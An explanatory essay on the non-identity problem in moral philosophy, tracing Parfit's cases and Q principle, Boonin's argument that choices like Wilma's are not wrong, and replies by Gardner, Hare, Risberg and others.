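# The non-identity problem: Derek Parfit and David Boonin on whether we can wrong future people

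## How our choices decide who will exist, and Parfit's first answer

The non-identity problem in moral philosophy is about choices that affect which people will later exist. For example, a girl has a child at fourteen instead of waiting until she is grown up, or a country uses up its resources instead of conserving them. In both cases, someone ends up with a life that contains serious burdens but is still worth living, meaning it is good on the whole for that person. But that person would never have existed if the girl or the country had chosen differently. So the choice has not made that person worse off, which makes it surprisingly hard to say what was wrong with it.

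The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the problem its name and the examples that philosophers still use. Parfit held that a choice of this kind can be wrong even though it is worse for no one. The American philosopher David Boonin later argued that such a choice is not wrong. Thomas Schwartz, Robert Adams and Gregory Kavka noticed the problem at about the same time as Parfit and wrote about it between 1978 and 1982. Kavka spoke of the "precariousness" of existence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*.

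### Who would have existed

Our existence is precarious in this way because each of us grew from one particular egg and one of millions of sperm cells. Suppose your mother had conceived a child a few seconds earlier or later. The egg would have been the same, but a different sperm cell would almost certainly have fertilized it, and the child would have had only some of your genes. Parfit suspected that the question of whether that child would have been you may have no answer, and he did not want his argument to depend on it. He therefore claimed only that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time when they did, you would in fact never have existed. A month later, the egg would have been different too.

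The words "in fact" matter because philosophers disagree about which of a person's properties are necessary, meaning that the person could not have lacked them. On what Parfit calls the Origin View, you could only have grown from the pair of cells you did grow from. On a rival view, what makes Kant Kant is a set of distinctive achievements, such as having written the *Critique of Pure Reason*, so he could have grown from other cells or even had other parents. But a philosopher who believes this should still agree that, if Kant's mother had conceived no child that month, nobody else would in fact have written the book. The argument depends only on this claim about what would have happened, which both sides can accept while disagreeing about what could have happened.

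A large economic policy changes where people work and whom they meet, so it changes who has children with whom. Even couples who would have met anyway have their children at different times. With each generation, more of the population owes its existence to the policy, and Parfit assumed that after three centuries this would be true of everyone in the community. To illustrate this, he asked how many of us could truly say that we would have existed even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

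Parfit sorted choices by whether the same people will ever live whichever option we take and, if not, whether the same number of people will.

- In a Same People Choice, neither the identities nor the number of people depends on what we do.
- In a Same Number Choice, different people will exist, but equally many of them.
- In a Different Number Choice, both the identities and the number change.

Most moral thinking is about Same People Choices, which can affect people even in the distant future without raising any puzzle. If I leave broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later, I have harmed that child, who would otherwise have walked through unhurt. Nearly everything we do also has some effect on who is conceived, but we usually cannot predict what difference this will make and can reasonably ignore it. The problem arises when we can predict that the people who will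 exist if we choose one way will be worse off than the different people who would exist if we chose another way.

### Two choices that are worse for no one

In Parfit's small-scale example, the 14-Year-Old Girl, a girl decides to have a child now. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start. The effects last throughout his life, though his life is predictably worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start.

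The girl's decision to have her child now is not worse for him, although most people want to tell her that it will be and that she should think of him. If she waits, he will never exist, and a life worth living is not worse for the person who has it than no life at all. This is true whether or not causing someone to exist can benefit that person, a question on which Parfit thought both answers defensible. If it can, she has benefited her son, and if it cannot, she has neither benefited him nor done anything worse for him.

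Someone might defend the natural objection by taking "her child" to mean whichever child she has. It is then true that her child would be better off if she waited. Parfit compares this to a general who always makes his the winning side. This would show military skill if he won his battles, but he could also do it by changing sides whenever he was about to lose. Similarly, her waiting would not improve any child's life, because a different child would be born instead. So the claim that her child would be better off seems to rest on a familiar principle about harming people, but it really rests on something else, which needs its own defence.

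The girl's decision also affects her, her family and perhaps the taxpayer, so someone could object to it on those grounds. Parfit's Depletion case avoids most of these objections. A community must choose whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. If it depletes them, the quality of life will be slightly higher over the next three centuries than under Conservation. After that, it will be much lower than under Conservation for many centuries, because people will have to find substitutes for what their ancestors used up. Parfit describes a milder version, in which these later people still live much better than we do now, and a harsher one, in which they live only about as well as people will on average over the coming century. In both versions their lives are worth living.

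The decline begins after three centuries, and nobody alive by then would have existed under Conservation, so the reasoning about the girl's son applies to millions of people. If causing people to exist cannot benefit them, Depletion is not worse for them than never existing. If it can, Depletion benefits all of them. People living in the first three centuries are slightly better off under Depletion. Oddly, then, a policy that lowers the quality of life for centuries is good for some people and worse for nobody.

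Does that settle the matter in favour of Depletion? It does if we accept the idea that, in Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone". This idea comes in two forms. Roberts (2016), in *Modal Ethics Part I The Nonidentity Problem*, distinguishes a telic form, which evaluates outcomes, from a deontic form, which evaluates acts. In the narrow version that matters here, they run as follows:

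- *Telic:* one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one.
- *Deontic:* an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one.

Both forms are attractive at first, and they give the same verdict on the two cases. If we set aside the effects on other people, the girl's having a child at fourteen is worse for no one, so by the telic principle the outcome is no worse than if she had waited, and by the deontic principle she does nothing wrong. Depletion is also worse for no one, so it does not make the future worse, and the community may choose it.

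Hardly anyone can believe this conclusion about Depletion, but avoiding it requires rejecting part of the argument. One can deny that the choice is worse for no one, find some other way in which it wrongs the people it creates, or give up the narrow principles, as Parfit did. Boonin keeps those principles and accepts the conclusion.

### Comparing lives instead of persons

Parfit argues only briefly against the telic principle. He says we may well accept it before we have thought about examples like Depletion. Once we have, the great lowering of the quality of life seems to be some moral reason against the policy, but the principle implies that it is no reason at all. This argument appeals to a judgement about a case, so it can only persuade people who share that judgement. Parfit was fairly open about this, and noted that some writers had accepted the opposite conclusion.

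Parfit's first suggestion for a reason against Depletion that doesn't depend on its being bad for anyone was the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. It compares two outcomes in which the same number of people would ever live, and its core is that "it would be bad if those who live are worse off" than the people who would have lived instead. (The revised text of the chapter, which circulates separately as Parfit's *The Non-Identity Problem*, replaces "bad" with "worse". This is an improvement, since the people in the milder version of Depletion are very well off and the complaint is only that others would have been better off still.) Q is impersonal because it ranks outcomes by how well people fare in them, not by whether any particular person gains or loses. The girl's son will probably have a worse life than the child she could have had later, so, by Q, his birth is the worse of the two outcomes.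 Depletion is also the worse outcome by Q if the same number of people would live either way.

Q has an uncomfortable consequence. If it would be better if the girl waited, then thirty years later it will still be true that it would have been better if she had waited. This means it would have been better if her actual son had never existed and another child had existed in his place. Parfit thought we could accept this, and added that he could accept it if he were the son. The claim does not imply that the son's existence is bad, or that his mother ought to regret having him. If she loves him, that is enough to make her lack of regret rational.

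The argument also needs a further premise to get from Q to the conclusion that choosing Depletion is wrong. Q is a claim about which outcome is worse. It contradicts the telic principle, but someone could accept Q and still believe that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. The further premise could be that we have a moral reason to avoid making outcomes worse, and that the small gains of the earlier generations do not outweigh it. Parfit mostly spoke of "some moral reason" against Depletion, which is a weaker claim than that Depletion is wrong.

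Parfit's own worry about Q was a different one: it applies only when the numbers are equal. Real policies on resources or energy will almost always change how many people live as well as who they are, and there Q has no implications at all. Nor can we simply stretch it, because several principles agree with Q where the numbers are equal and part company where they are not. Take two of the simplest. One ranks outcomes by the total of everyone's well-being, the other by the average. The total is the average multiplied by the number of people,

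total = *n* × average,

so if *n* is the same in both outcomes, whichever has the higher average also has the higher total, and the two principles cannot disagree. Now let *n* vary. Compare 100 people at a level of 10 with 250 people at a level of 5. The first outcome has the higher average, 10 against 5. The second has the higher total, 1,250 against 1,000. Q is compatible with both principles and gives no help in choosing between them.

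Parfit gave the name Theory X to whatever principle or principles we ought to accept here. Theory X would have to imply Q in Same Number Choices, explain why Q is true, and extend to Different Number Choices without implying something absurd. Parfit wrote that we would have a full solution to the non-identity problem only if we found such a theory, and *Reasons and Persons* does not contain one. One candidate, the total principle, leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The search for a better principle became a large part of the field now known as population ethics.

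### Does it matter that no one is worse off?

Q implies that a lower quality of life can be bad even when it is worse for no one, but it does not settle how bad. Parfit held the No-Difference View, on which a bad effect on future people counts just as much when it is worse for no particular person. He reports that when he first noticed the non-identity problem, he did not become any less concerned about future generations. Someone who rejects the No-Difference View might think that Depletion is objectionable, but less so than a policy that made future people worse off without changing who would exist.

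The main argument for the No-Difference View uses a pair of imaginary medical programmes. If a pregnant woman has Condition J, her child will have a certain disability, which a simple treatment can prevent. If a woman has Condition K when she conceives, her child will have the same disability. Nothing can cure Condition K, but it always disappears within two months. The disability is not trivial, though it leaves life clearly worth living. There is money for one of two programmes:

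- *Pregnancy Testing* would find the women with Condition J and treat them. Each year 1,000 children would escape the disability.
- *Preconception Testing* would find the women with Condition K and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. Each year they would have 1,000 children without the disability in place of 1,000 different children with it.

Together, the two conditions now cause the disability in 2,000 children each year, and either programme would reduce that number to 1,000. If we cancel Pregnancy Testing, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that we could have prevented in them, so our decision is worse for each of these children. If we cancel Preconception Testing instead, just as many children will have the disability, but our decision is worse for none of them, because their parents would have had different children under the programme.

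Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile, and he supported this intuition with an argument. Whichever programme we cancel, 1,000 people a year will live with the disability. (Parfit stipulated that they do not know whether anyone could have prevented it, so that resentment does not make their lives worse.) People whose disability we could have prevented are no worse off than people who could not have existed without it, so the one outcome is no worse than the other. If we fund Pregnancy Testing, the children it helps are lucky, but they had no stronger claim to help than the others would have had if we could have helped them. Parfit concluded that if Preconception Testing worked in even a few more cases, it would be the better programme.

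Not everyone accepts this. In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) describe a middle position, the person-affecting priority view, which they attribute to the philosopher Jeff McMahan. On this view, effects that are better or worse for no one matter, but less than effects that are better or worse for someone. If both programmes would prevent the same number of cases, we should fund Pregnancy Testing. We should fund Preconception Testing only if it would prevent enough additional cases to make up for the lower weight given to its effects. If those effects counted half as much, it would have to prevent over 2,000 cases a year to outweigh the 1,000 prevented by Pregnancy Testing.

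I do not think Parfit's argument quite refutes the middle position,

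## Boonin's case that the choice is not wrong, and Parfit's reply

The No-Difference View and the middle position both allow that a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for no one. David Boonin thinks that the choices in Parfit's cases are not wrong. He discussed the problem in a 2008 paper, *How to Solve the Non-Identity Problem*, and at greater length in a 2014 book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*. In most of the book, he objects to other people's solutions. He argues that if all these solutions fail, we should accept that the choices are not wrong, a conclusion nearly everyone else has tried to avoid.

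### Wilma's choice

Boonin's main case resembles the 14-Year-Old Girl, but without the complications of having a child so young. Wilma wants a baby. Her doctor tells her that if she conceives now, her child will have a serious disability but a life well worth living. If she first takes a pill once a day for two months, she will have a healthy child. The pill has no side effects and her insurance pays for it. Wilma finds waiting too inconvenient and conceives at once. She has a daughter, Pebbles, who is blind. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, a sighted boy called Rocks.

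Gardner's review of the book sets out Boonin's argument about this case, which in slightly shortened form runs:

- *P1:* Wilma's choice does not make Pebbles worse off than she would otherwise have been.
- *P2:* An act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- *P3:* Wilma's choice harms nobody other than Pebbles.
- *P4:* An act that harms no one wrongs no one.
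- *P5:* An act that wrongs no one is not morally wrong.
- *Conclusion:* Wilma does not act wrongly in conceiving Pebbles.

P1 and P2 imply that Wilma does not harm Pebbles. Together with P3, they imply that she harms nobody, so by P4 she wrongs nobody, and by P5 she does nothing wrong. Boonin calls this the Implausible Conclusion, and agrees that it seems implausible at first. Anyone who wants to avoid it must reject a premise. Philosophers who think that Wilma harms Pebbles usually reject P2, and those who think that she violates one of Pebbles's rights reject P4.

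Parfit rejects P5. If Wilma's choice is objectionable because a better-off child could have lived instead, then it can be wrong even if nobody has a complaint against her. Boonin keeps only the deontic one of the two narrow principles. He grants that Wilma's choice is "far worse from the point of view of overall human well-being", and denies only that this makes it wrong. The two philosophers therefore disagree about the further premise that Parfit needed to get from Q, which ranks outcomes, to a conclusion about how we ought to act.

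### Three tests for a solution

Boonin accepts that a premise can be false as stated and still be "true enough" for the argument. If someone secretly reads your diary and you never find out, they may wrong you without harming you, which would make P4 false. But Wilma does nothing of that sort to Pebbles, so P4 is still true enough here. A counterexample to a premise is therefore not enough to solve the problem, and Boonin sets three tests that a solution must pass.

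The first is *independence*, which means that we need a reason to reject a premise other than that rejecting it gets rid of the conclusion. Milano, in another review of the book, gives the example of someone who denies P5 only because Wilma's act would otherwise not be wrong.

The second is *robustness*. The reason must also defeat weaker versions of the premise that would still yield the conclusion. Kershnar (2015) objects to P3 on the ground that Wilma harms taxpayers, who might have to spend $650,000 more to educate a blind child. But we can change the story so that Wilma is rich and takes no public money. As Kershnar accepts, most people will still think that she acts wrongly, so the cost to taxpayers cannot explain that judgment.

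The third test, *modesty*, matters most. It requires that a solution not imply anything less plausible than the Implausible Conclusion. For example, rejecting P5 on the ground that Wilma is selfish would imply that every selfish act is wrong. Boonin mostly applies this test using the cases of two other women, which Woollard describes in a further review. Betty would slightly prefer to have a child, knows that any child of hers will be blind, and has one. Jane has two happy children and could have a third, whose effects on everyone else would balance out. She would slightly prefer not to, and doesn't. Boonin assumes that neither woman does anything wrong. If Pebbles has a complaint because she is blind, Betty's child seems to have the same complaint. And if it is wrong to pass up a better outcome, Jane seems to act wrongly.

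Parfit uses a similar pair of cases in a late paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). Any child Sarah has will die at forty. Clare will have such a child if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to eighty. Most of us think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait, although the two women would treat their children in the same way. Parfit infers that Clare's choice must be wrong because she could easily have had another child who lived twice as long, not because of what she does to her child. So Parfit and Boonin agree that many of the other solutions fail, and for much the same reason.

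### Making the conclusion easier to believe

One way to explain away our reaction to Wilma is that we mistake an unusual case for an ordinary one. When a parent could have prevented a child's blindness and did not bother, that same child could nearly always have been able to see. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, a reply to several critics, Boonin (2019) contrasts Wilma with a mother who blinds her sighted daughter soon after birth. The daughter would have good reason to resent this, to wish her mother had not done it and to want an apology. Pebbles has no such reason, because Wilma gave her the best life she could have given her. If we learned our reaction from ordinary cases, perhaps we should not trust it here. But this can hardly be the whole explanation, since Parfit understood that the case was unusual and still thought such choices wrong.

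Boonin also compares Wilma's choice with other acts that most people think permissible. For example, a rich person could save a distant child's life by giving a fairly small sum to an aid agency. Most people believe that it would be better to give the money, but not wrong to keep it. So we already accept a gap between what would be better and what morality requires. However, a natural explanation for this gap is that giving requires a sacrifice, and waiting would require almost none from Wilma.

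Another of Boonin's examples avoids this difficulty. You are not obliged to give a kidney to a stranger. If you do give one, Boonin thinks you may give it to a blind patient instead of a sighted patient who would have a better life, even though your sacrifice would be the same either way. Similarly, if you can save only one of two drowning children, you may save the one who is slightly nearer, even if that child is blind and the other is not.

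These cases are closer to Wilma's, but the blind patient already exists and will die without the kidney. She has as strong a claim to be saved as anyone else, which may be why we refuse to choose between patients by how well they will fare. Pebbles has no claim to be conceived, and nobody loses anything if Wilma waits. So someone can accept what Boonin says about the kidney and still think that Wilma ought to wait.

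The most formal of Boonin's supporting arguments combines Betty's choice with Jane's:

1. If you must choose between a blind child and no child, it is not wrong to have the blind child.
2. If you must choose between no child and a sighted child, it is not wrong to have no child.
3. If it is not wrong to choose A when the only alternative is B, and not wrong to choose B when the only alternative is C, then it is not wrong to choose A when the only alternative is C.
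4. So if you must choose between a blind child and a sighted child, it is not wrong to have the blind child.

Boonin's argument depends on its third step, which infers what is permissible in one pair of options from what is permissible in another. A rescue case of Parfit's makes this step look doubtful. Parfit used the case to show that the rightness of an act can depend on what else we could do; the application to Boonin's argument is this author's own. Suppose you can either save a stranger at great risk to yourself or do nothing. Both are permissible. Now suppose you can either save two strangers at the same risk or do nothing. Again, you may do nothing. By the third step, if your only options were to save one stranger or both, you could permissibly save one and leave the other to die, even though saving both would be no more dangerous. That is clearly false. In Parfit's version all three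 options are available at once, but removing the option of doing nothing does not make it any better to save only one.

An older example, from Parfit's *Acts and Outcomes* (1996), is even closer to Wilma's case. The paper replies to an article by Boonin, who was then publishing as David Boonin-Vail. In the example, a woman can have a child with a handicap that is not severe, have no child, or have the *same* child without the handicap. She may have the child with the handicap if the alternative is no child, and she may have no child if the alternative is the child without the handicap. But when she can have the same child either way, choosing the handicap would plainly be wrong. According to Parfit, Boonin agreed at the time that the merits of a choice can depend on which other choices are possible. If so, we have no general reason to expect that what is permissible in one pair of options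 will be permissible in another.

Boonin could answer that someone in each example has a complaint: the second stranger in one, and the child who could have been born without the handicap in the other. No one in Wilma's case has a complaint, so he could limit the third step to choices that wrong no one. But we would accept the limited version only if we already thought that a choice is not wrong when no one has a complaint about it, which is what P5 implies. The argument about pairs would then add nothing to the main argument. This may not trouble Boonin much because, as Gardner notes, he relies on the main argument to establish the conclusion and uses this one only to make it more believable.

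### The Risky Policy

Boonin's conclusion is much harder to accept when the choice leads to people's deaths. In the Risky Policy, a wealthy society is running out of fossil fuel. It can switch to a safe source of energy, or to one that will give its present members a slightly higher standard of living but produce toxic waste. Five hundred years later, the waste will leak and painlessly kill tens of thousands of people at the age of forty. Their lives are worth living, so, as with Depletion, the policy is worse for none of them. If Boonin's argument shows that Wilma's choice is not wrong, it also shows that choosing the source that produces toxic waste is not wrong. He calls this the Even More Implausible Conclusion.

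To make this conclusion easier to accept, Boonin asks us to imagine that the United States could save about as many lives by spending more on humanitarian aid, at about the same cost to its citizens. He finds it plausible that refusing would not be immoral. One could object that refusing aid only lets people die, while the Risky Policy kills them. But Boonin has already argued that the policy does not harm its victims, and he holds that without harm, the distinction between killing and letting die does not make the two cases very different. One could add that refusing aid leaves people worse off, which the Risky Policy does not.

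Woollard finds the Implausible Conclusion fairly easy to accept, but not its extension to policies such as this one, and remains convinced that something is wrong with them that has to do with the difference between doing and allowing harm. Woollard also points out that even if nobody has yet explained how we harm or wrong our descendants, that doesn't show that we don't. Boonin's comparison with aid depends on the stronger claim that we don't. Anyone who still suspects that the policy wrongs the people it kills will not find the two cases alike.

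### When the better choice costs nothing

Even if Wilma's choice is not wrong, there may be a moral reason against it. Gardner objects that Boonin's way of stating the problem hides this possibility. If you break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a drowning child, you do nothing wrong. But your promise still gave you a reason to go, and you might reasonably apologize afterwards. If you break it to shop online, that same reason makes your act wrong.

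Boonin had considered this in the book. He thinks that saying Wilma has a moral reason to wait is much like saying that it would be morally better for her to wait, and that the second claim raises no non-identity problem. Gardner replies that the two claims are different, since you had a reason to keep your lunch date even though keeping it would not have been better. Reasoning like Boonin's would also support the claim that Wilma has no reason at all to wait, which is even harder to believe. Boonin's 2019 paper answers Gardner's argument about harm, but not this one.

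Boonin might say that Wilma has a reason to wait but is not obliged to, just as a rich person has a reason to give to charity but is not obliged to. He would then need to explain why she is not obliged. In the case of charity, the explanation can be the sacrifice that giving requires, but that explanation fails if the better choice requires no sacrifice.

Parfit's reply to Boonin concentrates on such cases. He takes Boonin to hold that, in the cases that seem to raise the non-identity problem, an act that is worse for no one cannot be wrong. Parfit opposes this with a principle he labels (F), which holds that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we could instead do something that would be worse for no one, would violate no one's rights and would have no other moral flaw. If Wilma doesn't mind taking the pills, her having Rocks would be worse for no one, so by (F) it would be wrong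 for her to have Pebbles. Parfit expects Boonin to answer that in most real cases we can avoid the worse outcome only by taking on a significant burden ourselves. He thinks this would miss the point, because the question is not how much morality can demand of us, and a single act that is wrong although it is worse for no one is enough to make Boonin's principle false.

Parfit submitted a draft of this paper on 1 January 2017 and died early the next morning, before he could finish it. Jeff McMahan prepared it for publication. He warns in his notes that the main claim the paper attributes to Boonin is Parfit's understanding of Boonin's view, not a quotation. Parfit also calls the charity comparison Boonin's "main example". McMahan reports that Boonin wrote to say it was not, but too late for Parfit to revise the text. This matters because removing the cost weakens the charity comparison most.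 The kidney case does not depend on cost, but it does not count against (F), since giving the kidney to the sighted patient would be worse for the blind one.

Boonin's own tests may rule out (F), since he had already used them to reject a very similar principle. Milano quotes this "Moderate Principle", on which it is wrong to choose the worse of two acts at least when the other would have significantly better consequences, place no significant burden on you and violate nobody's rights. Boonin thinks this principle fails the test of independence, because the only reason to judge consequences impersonally is that doing so solves the problem. He thinks it also fails the test of modesty, because it seems to require us to create extra happy people, or to replace existing people with happier ones.

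The first of these objections does little to weaken Parfit's position. Boonin describes Wilma's choice as far worse for overall human well-being, so he can hardly object when Parfit says that it makes things go worse. (F) adds that we should not make things much worse when we could avoid doing so without burdening anyone, and this claim is appealing independently of the non-identity problem. Boonin also allows that P5 may be false of some other acts, such as failing to prevent human extinction when we easily could.

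The test of modesty is harder to pass. In Boonin's story, Wilma minds taking the pills, so waiting would be slightly worse for her and (F) does not strictly apply. We could extend (F) to cover small burdens, on the natural ground that if her choice would be wrong when waiting was no burden to her, a slight inconvenience can't make it right. But Jane's preference against a third child is also slight, so if an additional happy person would make things go much better, the extended principle seems to imply that Jane's choice is wrong too.

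One way to avoid condemning Jane is to deny that the burden on her is small. Boonin tries to block this reply by imagining a surrogate mother who would only slightly prefer to turn down $50,000 for carrying a child. Given what pregnancy involves, Woollard doubts that our judgements about the case reflect this stipulated slight preference. Another way is to deny that an additional happy life makes things go much better. Milano thinks that Boonin was wrong to suppose that the Moderate Principle requires us to create people whenever doing so would add to total welfare. So (F) is a strong objection to Boonin's general claim, but whether it can explain the original case without condemning Jane depends on what we should say when different numbers of people would exist, the question Parfit left to Theory X.

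### Lives not worth living

Boonin's argument also seems to permit choices worse than Wilma's. Suppose the child she conceives now, Sandy, would have a life only barely worth living. P1 to P5 still apply, so it is not wrong to have Sandy instead of Rocks. Boonin calls this the Most Implausible Conclusion and seems prepared to accept it, but he has also looked for a way to avoid it. He suggests that although you may give your kidney to a blind stranger, it may be wrong to give it to someone whose life is barely worth living when you could as easily give it to someone whose life would be far better. Perhaps having Sandy is wrong for a similar reason. But having Sandy is worse for no one, so if it is wrong, at least one of the premises is false, and we would need to know why that premise still holds for Pebbles.

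Risberg (2022), in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, applies the argument to a child whose life is not worth living. Suppose Wilma's child would be Dora, who will suffer terribly all her life, and whose life will be far from worth living. If Wilma had waited, Dora would never have existed. She would have had no level of well-being, not even zero, so she would not have been better off. By P2, Wilma does not harm her, and it follows from the other premises that Wilma may have Dora instead of Rocks to save herself the trouble of taking a pill. Risberg traces this result to the person-affecting idea behind the argument. Boonin applies that idea only to the wrongness of acts. The more radical view that Risberg associates with the philosopher David Heyd also applies it to outcomes, so that it would not even be worse if Pebbles existed instead of Rocks.

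Boonin's book contains the natural reply that someone like Dora would be better off if nobody had ever conceived her. But if a person who never exists can have a level of well-being, so can Rocks. He would have been better off if Wilma had waited, so she harms him by having Pebbles, and P3 is false. Boonin offered two other replies when he reviewed Risberg's article for the journal:

- We could widen P2, so that an act can also harm someone by making them exist in a condition not worth existing in, provided that they would not otherwise have existed in such a condition.
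- We could weaken P4, so that an act can wrong someone by violating their rights even if it does not harm them, and say that Wilma violates Dora's rights but not Pebbles's.

Risberg objects to the first reply by imagining that if Wilma had not conceived Dora at once, she would have conceived her an hour later, with the same terrible life. Dora would have existed in that condition anyway, so even on the wider account Wilma does not harm her. This is a real difficulty, but a familiar one for every account that compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and Boonin has replied to it elsewhere. His first reply therefore seems a reasonable repair, though it makes the account of harm more complicated.

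Risberg's answer to the second reply is more troubling. If we weaken P4, we could weaken it further and say only that an act does not wrong someone if it violates none of their rights and does not harm them *in any respect*. This version still allows that Wilma wrongs Dora. But it no longer supports the Implausible Conclusion, because Wilma's having Pebbles plausibly does harm Pebbles in one respect, by causing her to be blind. Boonin needs a reason to stop at his version, and by his own test of independence, that reason cannot be that it preserves his conclusion.

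## Attempts to show that future people are wronged after all

Many philosophers agree with Boonin that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone, but think that Wilma does wrong Pebbles. Their proposals must account for Parfit's comparison of Sarah, whose children would all die at forty, with Clare, who could wait and have a different child who would live to eighty. Parfit also describes Ruth, who is already pregnant with a child who has the same fatal disease. A painless treatment would let this child live to eighty.

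It would clearly be wrong for Ruth to refuse the treatment, since that would be much worse for her child. But Clare, like Sarah, gives her child forty good years that the child could not have had otherwise. If Sarah doesn't harm her child or violate the child's rights, neither does Clare. Parfit therefore looked to the other child Clare could have had to explain why her choice is wrong.

This argument is a little too quick, because other considerations may outweigh a reason in one case and not in another, as with the broken lunch date in Gardner's objection to Boonin. Sarah and Clare might have the same reason not to conceive, while only Sarah has a good enough reason to go ahead. She and her husband badly want a child, and they can neither have a healthier one nor adopt.

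Boonin's case of Betty removes most of this difference. All her children would be blind, but she would only slightly prefer having a child to having none. If a reason on Pebbles's behalf is strong enough to outweigh Wilma's dislike of waiting, the same reason on behalf of Betty's blind son, Bamm-Bamm, should outweigh Betty's slight preference. Yet Boonin finds it much harder to believe that Betty acts wrongly than to believe that Wilma does not. So to show that Wilma wrongs Pebbles, we need to find something she does to Pebbles that Betty does not do to Bamm-Bamm.

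### Harm that leaves nobody worse off

According to Boonin's premise P2, an act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been. One way to reject P2 is to hold that some states are bad for people whatever the alternative, and that putting someone in such a state harms them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions of this idea. Seana Shiffrin imagines a gold bar that falls from the sky, as a gift, and hits you on the head. The blow harms you even though you are better off on balance. Elizabeth Harman lists pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death as bad states. On this view, Wilma's choice harms Pebbles because it leads to a disability, even if Pebbles gains from it overall.

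Gardner (2015), in *A Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, shares the aim but doubts that a list of bad states can tell us what harm is. A surgeon who partly restores a blind man's sight leaves him with dim vision, which is a disability, but surely doesn't harm him. And a stroke that leaves a brilliant physicist with average intelligence does harm him, though there is nothing bad about average intelligence in itself. Gardner proposes the *existence account* instead:

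- An event harms you if and only if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for you.
- A state of affairs is a harm for you if and only if (i) it essentially involves a condition in respect of which you can be intrinsically better or worse off, and (ii) if you existed and the state of affairs had not obtained, you would be better off in that respect.

The important words are "if you existed". When we apply P2, we imagine that Wilma had acted differently, in which case Pebbles would never have existed. On Gardner's account, we imagine that Pebbles exists but isn't blind. Even if she had to be born blind to be Pebbles, she could have gained her sight at fifteen, and then she would have been better off. Gardner points out that we ordinarily think about diseases such as cystic fibrosis this way. We compare the patient's life with the life she would have without the disease, not with her never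 having existed. The account also gives the right result for the surgeon's patient. If he existed without dim vision, that would be because the surgeon had not operated, and he would be completely blind.

Boonin objects that, on this account, every parent harms their child by conceiving them. Suppose Mort is mortal and would be better off if he existed and were immortal. The account then implies that his parents harmed him by conceiving him. It also implies that Xavier's parents harmed him, because he was born without X-ray vision.

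Gardner has two answers to this. The earlier one is that the reason against causing a harm is weaker the more different the world would have to be for the harm to be absent. A world without death is very remote from ours, so Mort's parents have almost no reason not to conceive him, even if they do harm him. This seems a fair reply to Boonin's claim that every act of conception would be wrong. It conflicts with Parfit's No-Difference View, however, because it also makes the reason against Wilma's choice weaker than the reason against harming a child who would have existed anyway. Gardner welcomes this result. But the answer does not distinguish Wilma's choice from Betty's, since a world in which Bamm-Bamm is not blind is just as remote as one in which Pebbles is not.

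The second answer, from Gardner's (2019) *David Boonin on the Non-Identity Argument*, is that conceiving a child is only a condition of the child's eventual death, not its cause. Similarly, we don't blame the fall of Rome on the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, although there would have been no Rome without it. On this view, Wilma does cause Pebbles's blindness. Gardner leaves open which account of the distinction between causes and conditions is correct, but the choice matters. We might say that Wilma's timing made the difference between a blind child and a sighted one, whereas no timing would have given Mort's parents an immortal child. That would mean Betty doesn't cause Bamm-Bamm's blindness either, because she could only have a blind child. But then Wilma counts as a cause only because she could have had Rocks, which is Parfit's explanation again. If we leave Rocks out, Wilma's act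 is related to Pebbles's blindness exactly as Betty's is to Bamm-Bamm's.

So the case of Mort only shifts the burden of argument to Gardner, who can probably meet it, but the case of Betty remains a serious difficulty. Boonin also has another serious objection. Even if Gardner is right about what "harm" means, he can reword P4 to say that an act wrongs no one unless it harms someone *by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been*. On Gardner's account, Pebbles can truly say that Wilma harmed her, but this means that Wilma left her worse off than she would be in a world that Wilma had no power to bring about. Since Wilma did the best for her that anyone could have done, it is hard to see why Pebbles should resent this or want an apology.

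Gardner replies that P2 has odd consequences too. If Shooter shoots you, and someone else would have given you the same injuries if he hadn't, P2 implies that Shooter does not harm you. Boonin accepts this and finds it easier to believe than the existence account's implications. Most people will probably side with Gardner about Shooter. But someone could revise P2 to deal with a second gunman without changing what it implies about Pebbles, so the example does not show that Pebbles has a complaint.

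### "Her child", whoever that turns out to be

Perhaps we should ask whether Wilma's choice is worse for "her child", meaning whichever child she has, rather than for Pebbles in particular. Parfit noticed that waiting would be better for the mother's child in this sense, but he set the point aside. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "her child". On the *de re* reading, the phrase refers to one particular child. Caspar Hare argued in 2007 that we sometimes have duties to people *de dicto*, and Boonin regards this as the most promising objection to P1, the premise that Wilma doesn't make Pebbles worse off.

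Hare's example is Tess, who works on car safety. She introduces regulations that make injuries less severe, but they also change how people drive, so different people have accidents. Jill has a minor injury. Without the regulations, Jack would have been injured instead, and much more badly. Tess has made things better for the accident victim *de dicto*, which seems to be her job, but not *de re*, since the victim is Jill, who would otherwise have had no accident. Hare argues that Tess has this duty because her role gives her special duties to accident victims, and she can only help them *de dicto*, since who they are depends on what she does. The same seems to be true of Wilma, who has special duties to her child and whose actions determine who that child is.

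This proposal has an advantage over Gardner's. Wilma could have done better by "her child" and Betty could not, so it condemns only Wilma.

Boonin's first objection is that Tess's duty is to minimise harm, not to make accident victims as well off as possible. She shouldn't redirect accidents from frail people to robust ones who would lose more, even if the robust victims would still end up better off than the frail ones would have been. If Wilma's duty is likewise to minimise harm to her child, she fulfils it whichever child she has, because neither child is worse off for existing.

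Someone who accepts the existence account could answer that Pebbles suffers a harm that Rocks would have escaped. But that account does not combine well with Hare's proposal, because the best way for Betty to minimise harm to her child is to have no child, just as the best way to minimise harm to accident victims is to have no accidents. Hare therefore needs a duty to make one's child well off, and Tess's case does not establish one.

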